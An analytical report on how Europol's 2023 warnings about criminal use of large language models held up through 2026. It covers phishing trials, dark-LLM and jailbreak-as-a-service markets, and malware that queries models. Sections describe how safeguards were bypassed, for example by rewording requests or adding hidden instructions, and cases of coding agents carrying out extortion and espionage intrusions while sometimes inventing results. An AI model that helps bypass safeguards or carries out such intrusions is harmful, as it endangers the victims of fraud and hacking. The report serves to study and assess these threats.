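# How Europol's 2023 predictions on criminal use of large language models held up

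## What did Europol predict in March 2023?

Europol, based in The Hague, is the European Union's law enforcement agency. It helps the police forces of the 27 member states fight organised crime, cybercrime and terrorism. Much of this work is pooling and analysing information. Its brochure, *The European Union Agency for Law Enforcement Cooperation*, lists being the EU's "criminal information hub" first among its priorities.

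On 27 March 2023 Europol published a 14-page report, *ChatGPT* (2023), on how criminals could use the chatbot of that name, which the American company OpenAI had released four months earlier. The report was the first in a series called Tech Watch Flash, according to a press release that the Hawaii Department of Law Enforcement reposted as *The Criminal Use of ChatGPT* (2023).

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer prompts in ordinary language and write computer code. In March 2023 the version open to everyone used GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had just released its successor, GPT-4, to paying subscribers. ASIS International, in *Europol Research Shares How ChatGPT*, put the number of users at 100 million. Microsoft was building the technology into its search engine, and Google had announced a rival. Most of ChatGPT's training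 data stopped at September 2021, and Europol noted that its answers sounded plausible but were "often inaccurate or wrong".

### How Europol tested ChatGPT

The report came from the Europol Innovation Lab, which follows new technology and advises European police forces about it. EU justice and home affairs ministers had called for such a unit in October 2019. Before this report, the Lab had published a study of deepfakes, which are synthetic video, images or audio that imitate a real person. Europol (2023) reported in September 2023 that the team had sixteen people.

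For the ChatGPT report, the Lab brought in specialists from across the agency in operational analysis, organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and information technology. In a series of workshops, they gave GPT-3.5 criminal requests and some police ones, and examined the answers. They chose ChatGPT because it was the best-known and most widely used publicly available model. Europol later repeated the criminal requests on GPT-4, which OpenAI had presented as less likely to respond to forbidden requests. All of them still worked, and some of the harmful answers were more advanced than before.

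Europol's public report provides limited experimental evidence. It does not give the number of workshops or requests or the rate of refusal, and it does not compare ChatGPT users with people attempting the same tasks through a search engine. "All of them still worked" therefore shows that experts could obtain each kind of answer, but not how often an ordinary offender would have done so. A longer, more detailed version, which went only to law enforcement, may fill some of these gaps.

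### The seven warnings

Europol did not number its warnings, and it spread them over several chapters. Sorted by subject, there are seven that later events can test.

1. Phishing and online fraud would improve. Phishing messages pose as a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or access. With LLMs, Europol wrote, criminals can produce them "faster, much more authentically, and at significantly increased scale". Spelling mistakes would no longer give the sender away, even one with "only a basic grasp of the English language". Among the uses it named were fake investment offers and business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague, supplier or executive to have a payment redirected.
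2. Chatbots could join up with deepfakes. Linking LLMs to other AI services, such as generators of synthetic media, "could open up an entirely new dimension of potential applications".
3. Criminals could get chatbots of their own. Europol called these "dark LLMs": chatbots hosted on the dark web without safeguards, or models trained on harmful data. They "may become a key criminal business model of the future". Europol wrote this some months before WormGPT, the first such product to attract wide attention, came to light.
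4. Safeguards would stay easy to bypass. Users could get round many of them "fairly easily" by rewording a request, and there was "no shortage of new workarounds". A method of getting a model to answer what its developer has trained it to refuse is known as a jailbreak.
5. People without skills would get working malicious code and criminal know-how. ChatGPT's code "enables someone without technical knowledge to exploit an attack vector", that is, a way into a victim's system. The same went for learning about other crimes, from burglary to terrorism and child sexual abuse.
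6. Skilled offenders would gain too. They could use the better models to "further refine or even automate" sophisticated methods.
7. Propaganda and disinformation would become cheap to make. ChatGPT produces authentic-sounding text "at speed and scale", which lets users spread a chosen narrative "with relatively little effort".

Much of this was observation. Europol said that in March 2023 anyone could already produce convincing fraud messages, propaganda and simple malicious code, and evade the safeguards. Dark LLMs and the combination of LLMs with deepfakes were forecasts. The warning about skilled offenders falls between observation and forecast. Europol put it in the present tense because it said GPT-4 understood code better and corrected more errors than GPT-3.5, but it cited no offender who had benefited. It also added forecasts to most of its observations, expecting phishing and disinformation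 to become harder to tell from human writing and calling improvement in the coding tools "inevitable".

None of the seven predictions includes a date, a probability or a quantity. The closest Europol came to a deadline was "in the coming years". "Significantly increased scale" has no baseline, and "a key criminal business model" could describe a dozen sellers or several thousand. Such forecasts are hard to refute, and anyone scoring them first has to decide what would have counted as a miss.

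Europol qualified its claims. It conceded that all the information ChatGPT gave out was already freely available on the internet, but said the chatbot made it much easier to use by answering follow-up questions and laying out specific steps. It described the malicious tools as "only basic", such as fake login pages and simple scripts. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had quickly closed the best-known jailbreak, called DAN, and that no working version existed when the report went to press. Europol softened most of its statements about the future with "may" or "could", but its conclusion said that it "will become easier than ever" to commit crimes without prior knowledge. It also twice called its examples "merely a glimpse" of what LLMs could do, which protected it from the criticism that it had foreseen too little.

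The publicity was somewhat less careful than the report. The report uses the phrase "grim outlook" in its passage on malicious code, but the statement quoted in Reuters's *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook* (2023) applies it to criminal exploitation of LLMs in general. Computer Weekly's *Europol warns cops to prep for malicious AI abuse* added that security specialists thought new malware written with LLMs was a somewhat longer-term prospect.

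Europol wanted the report to raise awareness and get police forces to prepare. An agency with that job has reason to mention threats that may never arise, because a force that prepares unnecessarily loses some time, while one that misses a new kind of crime leaves victims unprotected. Including a warning can therefore be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

### Capability, adoption and harm

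Europol wrote that malicious actors had "quickly exploited" ChatGPT to create malware. As evidence, it cited a December 2022 blog post from the security firm Check Point, whose researchers had used ChatGPT to build a complete attack, from a spear-phishing email (a phishing message aimed at one chosen person) to a program that gives the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. This demonstration showed that ChatGPT could help build such an attack, but not whether any criminal had used it to do so.

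Each warning therefore needs testing at three levels. Capability is what the models can do. Adoption is what criminals do with them, how many do it, and how routinely. Harm is the resulting damage, such as money lost, systems broken into, or voters misled.

A researcher can confirm that a model is capable of writing phishing emails by asking it for a message from a supplier announcing a change of bank account, and getting one in the right tone with no mistakes. Establishing adoption requires evidence of real offenders doing the same, such as chat logs on a seized laptop or accounts that an AI company has closed for fraud.

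Harm is even harder to assess. The takings of a fraud campaign equal the number of people its messages reach, multiplied by the share who pay and the average payment. If a gang reaches 10,000 people, one in a thousand pays, and the average payment is €2,000, it takes €20,000. Using a language model might raise the share who pay by improving the prose, or the number of messages by speeding up the writing. But if spam filters catch the extra messages, and the people who pay would have believed a clumsier email anyway, the gang saves writing time but still takes €20,000. Even a rise in losses would not show that language models caused it, since gangs can also recruit more staff, buy better stolen data or advertise more widely.

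A warning is accurate if the evidence up to December 2026 supports it at the level its wording reached, whether capability, adoption or harm. Europol's statement that criminals can create fraud messages faster is a claim about capability, so it would be unfair to mark it wrong because losses didn't rise. "A key criminal business model" is a claim about adoption, since a business needs customers. A warning is overstated if events fell clearly short of its wording, and too cautious if they went well past it, as they would if tools that Europol called basic came to do an expert's work. The same warning can get different verdicts at different levels, and this report gives no verdict on harm where nobody has measured it.

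### The evidence since 2023

Europol has returned to the subject in three regular assessments. The Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) is its yearly report on cybercrime. The latest edition, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), is based mainly on intelligence about major investigations that Europol's cybercrime centre supported in 2025. It also uses expert knowledge, outside reports and open sources. Europol describes the material as primarily qualitative.

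The EU Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment (EU SOCTA) covers organised crime as a whole and appears every four years, most recently on 18 March 2025 (Riehle, 2025, *EU-SOCTA 2025*). For the latest edition, *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), Europol combined its own data with open sources and questionnaires filled in by member states and other countries. It also invited private companies to contribute for the first time. Analysts then ranked the threats using indicators such as the offenders' expertise and how a type of crime is likely to develop. Member states could propose amendments before publication.

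The annual EU Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (TE-SAT) has a firmer statistical basis. Member states report their terrorist attacks, arrests and convictions, each according to its own national law. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) gives 45 attacks and 486 arrests for 2025. These totals don't show what chatbots contributed to any of them, so Europol relies on descriptions and individual cases for that.

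Intelligence from investigations can establish that offenders use a method, but it is a poor guide to how many do, because the cases that reach Europol are not a representative sample of crime. Europol is also partly assessing its own predictions when it reports on criminal use of AI. Some of its later statements about LLMs come from industry. The 2026 IOCTA cites a publication by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in its passage on malicious models on the dark web, and it credits "industry intelligence" for the finding that fraudsters frequently rely on jailbroken public models. When Europol and a security firm agree, they may therefore be relying on the same source.

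Security firms see far more attacks than the police do, but they sell the defences, so they gain from alarm. Their counts of AI-written messages also depend on recognising machine-written text, and in 2023 Europol rated the accuracy of the known detection tools as "still very low".

AI companies hold some of the best evidence of criminal adoption, because they can read what offenders typed into their models. But a company can't see what criminals do with a rival's service or with models they download and run privately, and it seldom learns whether a fraud succeeded.

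Researchers who study criminal forums can see what sellers offer and what buyers complain about, but advertisements don't show whether anything was sold. The researchers also miss groups that admit members only by invitation. That gap is probably growing, since Europol reports in the 2026 IOCTA that users are leaving established forums such as BreachForums and XSS for smaller, invitation-only spaces.

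## Did AI make phishing and fraud more convincing and more common?

Researchers can test whether LLMs can write convincing phishing by sending people fake emails and counting who clicks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) did this with 101 volunteers from around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails.

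The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25. One group received an ordinary scam email, toned down until email providers stopped blocking it. Another received an email written by human phishing experts. The other two groups received personalized emails from an AI tool. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the web and compile a profile of each person, then Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a message based on that profile. One of these groups received the messages unedited, while a human could correct the other group's messages before they were sent.

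The ordinary scam got 12% of its recipients to click. The experts' email and the AI's messages each got 54%, and the AI's messages with human corrections got 56%.

The tie between the AI and the experts is weak evidence that they were equally effective. In a group of 25, one click moves the rate by four percentage points, and a true gap of 20 points in either direction would have been compatible with the result. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join research projects, while the AI tailored every message. The AI's savings in time and money are harder to dispute. Doing its job by hand for four targets took the researchers about 34 minutes per target, while the tool needed no human time and cost about four cents per email. Safeguards did little to prevent this, since most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the request just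 said "email". The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), uses the same 101 participants, so it does not count as a second result.

### A larger experiment

AI performed much worse than a human writer in a much bigger trial. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its awareness training. Their software searched the web for each email address and found public information on about half the staff. Open models running on the researchers' own hardware then turned the first five search results into a profile and an email.

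The software wrote to 3,310 people in this way. A security researcher, who had the same kind of information and seven minutes per target, wrote to another 100. Everyone else received a generic email, either a password-reset message based on a template from earlier training or a survey invitation that GPT-4o had written.

| Type of email | Clicks in the trial by Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in the trial by Czybik and colleagues |
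|---|---|---|
| Generic, from existing material | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, by an LLM | not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, by a human | 54% | 24.2% |
| Targeted, by an LLM | 54% | 10.0% |
| Targeted, by an LLM with human corrections | 56% | not tested |

Fluent prose alone did not make phishing more effective. GPT-4o's survey invitation did no better than the old password-reset template. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a field study in a large organisation, also found broadly similar results for LLM-written and human-written messages.

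Personalisation by LLMs raised the click rate, but probably by less than the almost threefold gain that Czybik and colleagues report. That figure compares people with a public profile to people who mostly had none. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees with public profiles. Between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the subgroup, which suggests the gain was closer to double. The third of targets with the longest profiles clicked least often, at 6.3% compared with about 12% for the others. Given more material, the models tended to paraphrase it and drift off the subject.

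The university test differed from real attacks in ways that partly offset each other. Staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every rate, and criminals can rent stronger models than the ones the researchers ran themselves. But the university also exempted the emails from its spam filter. That may not have mattered much, because when the researchers ran 3,949 of their emails through the filter, it flagged only one.

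Better filters are possible. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged no genuine ones by mistake. But the test included only 18 genuine emails, far too few to show how often such a filter would block legitimate email.

The human had a better click rate, but a criminal may care more about the time and money required. The security researcher spent almost twelve hours to get 24 clicks, while the software got 330 for about $120 of searching and computing. Europol's claim about speed and scale therefore holds up well. Its claim that the messages would be "much more authentic" holds in comparison with bulk phishing, but in the larger experiment the LLMs still did noticeably worse than a careful human. Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so the gap may have narrowed since.

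### How much malicious email does AI write?

*Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (Barracuda, 2025) provides the best measurement of what criminals actually do. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security firm Barracuda ran detection software over malicious and unwanted emails from February 2022 to April 2025. By the end of that period, the software attributed 51% of spam to AI, but only 14% of business email compromise.

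Europol's doubts about AI-text detectors apply to any such figure, but the researchers could partly account for the detector's mistakes. They assumed that people had written practically all email sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they treated anything the software flagged from that time as a mistake. If it wrongly flagged two in every hundred of those older emails, then flagged 51 in every hundred in 2025, mistakes of that kind could explain only a few of the 51. So a detector that is too unreliable to judge one email can still give a fair estimate for a large collection.

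The method doesn't show how many AI-written emails pass as human, and people may have picked up chatbot phrases in their own writing. It also doesn't distinguish emails a model wrote from those it only tidied up. Spam includes ordinary unwanted advertising, so the 51% figure doesn't cover fraud alone.

Estimates of AI use in business email compromise, where Europol's warning was more specific, differ widely. VIPRE Security Group, which also sells email defences, put the AI-written share at 40%, according to Security Magazine. VIPRE also classed nearly half of all the spam it detected as business email compromise, which suggests it defines the term much more broadly than Barracuda, whose typical case is a wire transfer request sent to a senior person. Barracuda's lower figure is safer to use because its method is public and includes a check against older email.

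Criminals made fairly modest use of the models, improving their English but keeping their old tactics. Barracuda found that the AI-written emails were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and sometimes came in several reworded versions, apparently to test which got past filters and attracted clicks. They conveyed no more urgency than human-written ones. The improvement in English is close to Europol's prediction that spelling mistakes would stop giving fraudsters away. Most recipients in the data lived in countries where English is widely spoken, so the figures are a poor guide to phishing in Dutch or Polish, where foreign gangs could benefit more from help with the language.

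### Cloned voices and faked video calls

Europol's second warning was that chatbots could be linked to deepfakes. The best-known deepfake frauds show large losses, but little sign of a chatbot.

In early 2024, an employee of the British engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arup later confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Early in the investigation, Hong Kong police said the fraudsters appeared to have downloaded videos in advance and added synthetic voices, and that the figures on screen gave orders without any real conversation. If so, the call needed no language model, because the fraudsters did not have to generate replies to the employee. They also sent the employee written messages, which an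 LLM could have drafted, but police did not report that one had.

AI's role is less clear in the impersonation of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister. In February 2025 callers posing as Crosetto or his staff asked some of Italy's richest business people for money, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, transferred almost €1 million, which Italian police traced to a Dutch account and froze. The calls and the payment are well established. Many news outlets reported that software had cloned Crosetto's voice, but the public evidence for this was mainly what people heard on the phone. Even if the voice was cloned, a person could have spoken through voice-changing software, with no LLM involved.

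Voice bots match Europol's warning better. In the 2026 IOCTA, Europol reports that fraud centres increasingly use bots to speak to potential victims "at industrial volume" and pass the promising ones to human staff. A bot that holds even a short conversation has to produce speech and decide what to say, and an LLM is the obvious tool for the second task. But Europol doesn't give the number of bots or calls, or describe a particular case. The report is therefore evidence that fraud centres have combined LLMs with synthetic speech, but it doesn't support any estimate of how common this is.

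### What the loss figures can show

The first large official count of AI-related fraud appeared in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints that victims filed with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The center counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and business email compromise for only $30 million.

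A complaint counts as "AI-related" if the information in it refers to AI. This can make the count too high, because someone who lost money on a fake trading program advertised as "AI-powered" could qualify even if the fraudster used no AI. It can also make the count far too low, because victims rarely know how a fraudster worked. A parent who gets a distressed call from a "daughter" finds out that the voice was fake when the real daughter picks up the phone, but a person who fell for a well-written email cannot tell from the text whether a gang member, a translator or a chatbot wrote it.

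Figures for business email compromise show how large this blind spot could be. Barracuda's detectors attributed 14% of such emails to AI by April 2025. In the FBI's data for that year, 135 of 24,768 complaints about this crime mentioned AI, about 0.5%. The two datasets are not directly comparable, but one would expect a gap this wide if victims rarely notice AI-written text. The FBI's count probably captures deepfakes better than LLM use.

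The FBI says the gap between AI-related investment losses and total investment losses of more than $8 billion shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't show it, because the figures would look the same if most investment fraudsters worked without AI.

The overall rise in fraud losses cannot simply be credited to LLMs, because losses were growing even faster before Europol's warning. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. They doubled again by 2025, but that took three years instead of two. The FBI first recorded AI as a category in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for AI-related losses to compare with.

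### Other reasons why fraud is growing

Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime, and much of its explanation doesn't involve language models. It particularly emphasises SIM boxes, devices that hold hundreds of phone SIM cards. Criminals use them to send text messages in bulk, make cheap calls and register accounts under thousands of numbers. Europol says most online fraud operations now rely on collections of these devices.

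In October 2025, authorities in Austria, Estonia, Latvia and Finland, with Europol's support, arrested seven Latvians who had run a service renting phone numbers to other criminals. They had at least 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 SIM cards, and customers had used the numbers to open more than 49 million online accounts. Most of the frauds involved phishing for access to victims' email and bank accounts. Europol puts the damage in the millions of euros and says the full extent is still emerging. Europol does not mention AI in its account of the case. An LLM can write phishing messages in bulk, but criminals still need a way to deliver them, and in this case they relied on a large stock of hardware and SIM cards.

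Fraudsters also reach victims through advertising. Europol reports that fraud involving fake cryptocurrency investments now happens largely on very large online platforms, where middlemen buy advertisements and pass the people who respond on to fraudsters. AI may help here too. The FBI describes fake videos of celebrities and company heads endorsing investments, as well as AI-written conversations that look different to each victim. But the platform finds an audience for an advertisement whether or not AI was used to make it.

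Criminals also sell each other the parts of a fraud that used to take expertise. Europol describes a market for "drainers", programs that empty a victim's cryptocurrency wallet after the victim approves a disguised transaction, and for remote computers that hide a fraudster's location. Online banks that open accounts quickly give gangs somewhere to send the money. Labour can also be cheap, since criminal organisations in Southeast Asia force victims of human trafficking to run cryptocurrency investment scams, according to the FBI. These scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, eight times the losses in all AI-related complaints, although the two figures overlap.

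AI can make each of these methods more productive, which is why a clean division of the losses between them may be impossible.

### From better emails to automated fraud

Europol's findings have become more specific over time. In EU SOCTA 2025, it expected online fraud to outgrow other forms of organised crime, helped by AI and the supply of stolen data. In the 2025 IOCTA, *Steal, deal and repeat*, it said that LLMs were making social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or access) more effective.

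The 2026 edition describes the methods in more detail. Europol writes that generative AI lets gangs outside the EU personalise their stories and target EU citizens quickly and in large numbers. It mentions more convincing impersonation of bank helpdesks and police officers, and more realistic CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as the head of a company to get a payment made. Gangs also use AI to help with coding and write scripts for call-centre staff. Europol sees major investigations, and its findings about adoption fit what it predicted in 2023. But none of the three assessments gives the share of fraud that involves AI.

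The 2026 IOCTA adds a forecast that agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little human direction, is "set to raise the threat" from online fraud "to unprecedented levels". Europol expects these systems to replace labour-intensive work with an "autonomous digital workforce". It is less consistent about how much criminals already use them. Europol writes in the fraud chapter that agentic AI "remains a developing driver for crime", but in the outlook that criminals have "already begun" to use systems that can run entire criminal workflows.

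Capability is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built in 2024 could already find information about a target, write the email, send it and record the click. Turning clicks into money also requires bank accounts, ways to launder the proceeds, and often long conversations with the victim. Automating that work could change how many people a gang can defraud at once.

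Like the 2023 predictions, this one is weak because it gives no date or baseline. Losses reported to the FBI have risen every year since 2020, so another year like the last would bring "unprecedented levels" of fraud with or without agentic AI.

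## Did criminal chatbots and AI-written malware arrive as warned?

A chatbot for criminals was already in development when Europol warned of "dark LLMs". In March 2023 a member of Hack Forums, an English-language site where users trade hacking tools, announced a project called WormGPT. He put it on sale in June, promising an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". It cost €100 a month, €550 a year or €5,000 for a private installation, according to Sancho and Ciancaglini's *Hype vs. Reality*, the first of several studies of criminal AI by the security firm Trend Micro.

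WormGPT worked, at least for phishing. The security firm SlashNext asked it for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". But Europol had already obtained convincing fraud messages from ChatGPT. The investigative news site Krebs on Security (2023) traced WormGPT's seller, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. He said it ran on GPT-J 6B, a free model much weaker than the one behind ChatGPT, and credited its abilities to a large set of extra training data, which he did not disclose. He also said it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI".

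WormGPT's seller said roughly 200 customers had paid. If each had bought a year's licence, they would have paid €110,000 in total, to be split among several programmers. He was also adding his own restrictions on subjects including ransomware (malware that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment). On 8 August 2023, the day the interview appeared, he stopped selling WormGPT and blamed the media attention.

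Researchers could verify much less about FraudGPT, which sellers began advertising in July 2023. Netenrich, the security firm that discovered it, listed its price as $200 a month or $1,700 a year. Paganini (2023) reported in *FraudGPT, a new malicious generative AI tool appears in the threat landscape* that the promised features included "undetectable malware". Sancho and Ciancaglini found it on the messaging service Telegram for $90 a month, alongside three similar products from the same reseller. They found advertisements and demonstration videos but no proof that any of the four products worked, and by August the channel had removed all four. Sophos, another security firm, read four criminal forums and found users alleging that some of these chatbots were scams.

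### From criminal models to rented jailbreaks

By May 2024, WormGPT was still the only criminal product that had looked to Trend Micro's researchers like a real model trained on malicious data. Most sellers had found an easier business, which the company's follow-up study, *Back to the Hype*, calls jailbreak-as-a-service. Customers get anonymous access to an ordinary commercial model and prompts that bypass its safeguards. When the AI company blocks a prompt, the seller supplies a new one.

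Some sellers were open about this. Others, such as the seller of BlackhatGPT, claimed to have a new model. But the BlackhatGPT demonstration video showed a web address where the researchers found only a chat window that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's model.

The same business dominated the market at the end of 2025, when Ciancaglini and Sancho's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. Their most detailed example is Xanthorox, a chatbot that costs $300 a month. Its seller claims to run an uncensored model on his own machines. The researchers tested it and concluded that it almost certainly passes requests to one or more mainstream models, apparently including Google's Gemini, by a route that hides the source of the answers. If so, customers are paying for a commercial model with hidden instructions, and perhaps some extra training,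 that stop it from refusing.

WormGPT survived mainly as a name, which sellers with no apparent link to the original reused. Information Security Buzz reported versions that ran on the commercial model Grok and the open model Mixtral. A free competitor, KawaiiGPT, relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2.

This arrangement makes economic sense because training a competitive model costs far more than a small criminal business can afford, while a jailbreak lets the seller use a model that an AI company has already paid to train. The product also improves whenever the company releases a better model. However, the company can close the seller's account.

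### Free uncensored models

Criminals can avoid that risk by downloading a model and running it themselves. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for suitable models on Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. They mapped how 17,104 models were related to each other and to training data known to be harmful or stripped of refusals. From this they classed 11,598 models as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84 and found that all of them were uncensored.

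That number is weak evidence about crime. The most downloaded model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model that its developer released without moderation. Many legitimate projects build on it. On three underground forums, the researchers found only 32 listings related to uncensored models. The main uses were erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking.

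Dark LLMs may also have stayed a small business because experienced forum members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT. A criminal who can follow those instructions has little reason to pay for a subscription. But quality was still an obstacle. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no uncensored model available for download was as powerful as the adapted Gemini model that Xanthorox seemed to use.

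### Is the market growing?

Advertising seems to have increased sharply in early 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Halcyon, an anti-ransomware company, counted posts mentioning AI-powered tools across 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five criminal markets. It found 38 in December and 1,486 in February. Most offers were for jailbroken or stolen AI services, with stolen ChatGPT accounts starting at ten cents.

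However, one seller can post the same offer many times, and some offers are fake. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums by researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, found more AI services on offer after January 2026. It also found a notable increase in scams, often involving fake access to Anthropic's model Claude.

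In the 2026 IOCTA, Europol calls the dark web "an important hub" for malicious LLMs. This is consistent with its finding that fraudsters often use jailbroken public models, because Europol counts commercial products adapted to remove their filters as malicious. Xanthorox would meet that definition. But Europol does not say how many sellers, customers or sales there are, so its statement does not show that dark LLMs became the "key criminal business model" it had said they might become.

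### Did safeguards stay easy to bypass?

Getting past the safeguards of the big commercial models became harder. In the forum posts that Hughes and colleagues studied, users had early successes with jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. By 2026 the methods they shared had grown increasingly elaborate. Some users switched to open models, where an old jailbreak keeps working because the downloaded copy never changes, but these models were slower and generally much less useful.

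Europol was therefore right that new workarounds would keep appearing, but "fairly easily" describes 2023 better than 2026. The market for jailbreaks is a sign that they are no longer so easy, since few people would pay for something they could easily do themselves. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even imperfect safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale misuse, especially by beginners.

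Safeguards do less to prevent misuse when a request looks innocent. This applies to code as well as phishing emails, because a program that copies files or sends messages in bulk can have both legitimate and criminal uses.

### Did AI turn beginners into hackers?

Europol warned that ChatGPT would let people without technical knowledge attack computer systems. Unit 42 similarly says that WormGPT's ability to write code helps less-skilled criminals. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of this in CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels.

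They searched it for AI-related words and kept the 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Software sorted these by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them closely. They chose some at random and some by topic, and used a language model to pick out others about coding with AI. The model's selection alone would have made AI coding look far more common than it was, because the researchers had set the model to select discussions on that subject. One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

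AI mostly helped people who could already program. They used it to find errors, look up commands and write routine code, often for legal jobs or hobbies. Beginners gained little because they could not tell which part of the code was wrong or what to ask for next. The researchers found no credible account of a forum user using an LLM to discover a new software vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware. They also found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with dark LLMs.

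Beginners mostly used ready-made scripts instead. Cybercriminals had been selling each other finished tools for years, so a lack of programming skill was less of an obstacle than Europol's warning implied. According to the 2026 IOCTA, public ransomware programmes let almost anyone sign up and carry out attacks in return for a share of the ransom, and access to the latest version of LockBit, a well-known brand, costs a little over €400.

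A forum study can miss closed groups and people who keep a profitable method to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had made a real difference, they would expect someone to be selling tools or guides based on it, as happened with earlier techniques. This argument is weaker for AI than for older tools because the best product is already sold to the public. When forum users asked for bots that could browse websites for them, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own.

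People with little skill have used chatbots to produce malware. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a 25-year-old man with no background in IT who had used several chatbots to create a ransomware-like program. No damage from it came to light. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a seller based in Britain who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic, which could read his conversations with Claude, judged that he could not have written the encryption or the features for avoiding detection on his own.

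These cases confirm that what Europol warned about was possible, and the British case shows that it could be a business, but they don't show that it was common. The British seller's customers gained little they couldn't have bought elsewhere, since human programmers were already selling ransomware at similar prices.

Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026. From January, forum users adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and many who finished a project found they couldn't make money from it.

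### Malware that asks a model for code

The most eye-catching development among skilled offenders in 2025 was malware that contacts a language model while running to generate new code. Ciancaglini and Sancho list five examples. One of them, LameHug, was used in attacks on Ukrainian state agencies. It requested code from a model hosted on Hugging Face to search the infected computer and send out what it found. Ukraine's cyber response team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. Another, PromptFlux, was unfinished when Google described it, with some features still switched off.

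The most famous example, PromptLock, was a prototype built by researchers at New York University, not by criminals. The ransomware used a model to write its own code. The security firm ESET announced its discovery in August 2025, and the researchers published a paper on it two days later.

The technique stayed marginal because it makes malware less reliable. A program that uses a commercial model needs an access key, which works like a password. Once the AI company notices the abuse and cancels the key, every copy of the malware that uses it loses access to the model. PromptLock avoided this by running a model on the victim's own computer, but that required an 11-gigabyte download, which is hard to hide. The model also writes different code each time, so an attack on a hundred computers may fail on some of them. It is usually simpler for an attacker to have a model write the code once, test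 it, and send every victim the version that works.

That kind of help is hard to measure because it leaves few traces in the finished malware. Europol writes that ransomware groups can change their names and tools more easily thanks to leaked code, rented platforms and "AI-powered code-assembly tools". It saw more than 120 ransomware brands in 2025 but does not estimate how many used AI.

### AI agents in real break-ins

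AI agents can also run the code they write. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The agent looked for weak points, collected passwords and moved through the victims' networks. It analysed the stolen financial records to help set the ransom, which in some cases exceeded $500,000. This went well beyond the "basic" tools Europol described in 2023.

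The best-known case of 2025 was espionage. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty companies and government agencies and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Outside researchers questioned that figure, and Anthropic said that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. The group relied largely on standard, freely available hacking tools, which Claude operated at high speed.

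Ciancaglini and Sancho warn against drawing conclusions about ordinary crime from such a case. State-backed groups have money, skilled staff and specific targets, and can spend months getting an agent to work. Most criminals want a quick return and will take whichever victim is easiest. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users who used agents in the first half of 2026 mainly had them do dull administrative work and run fake accounts.

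In the 2026 IOCTA, Europol says that criminals already use agents to run entire workflows, but it gives no example. The extortion case comes close, but a person still chose to run the campaign and directed the agent.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

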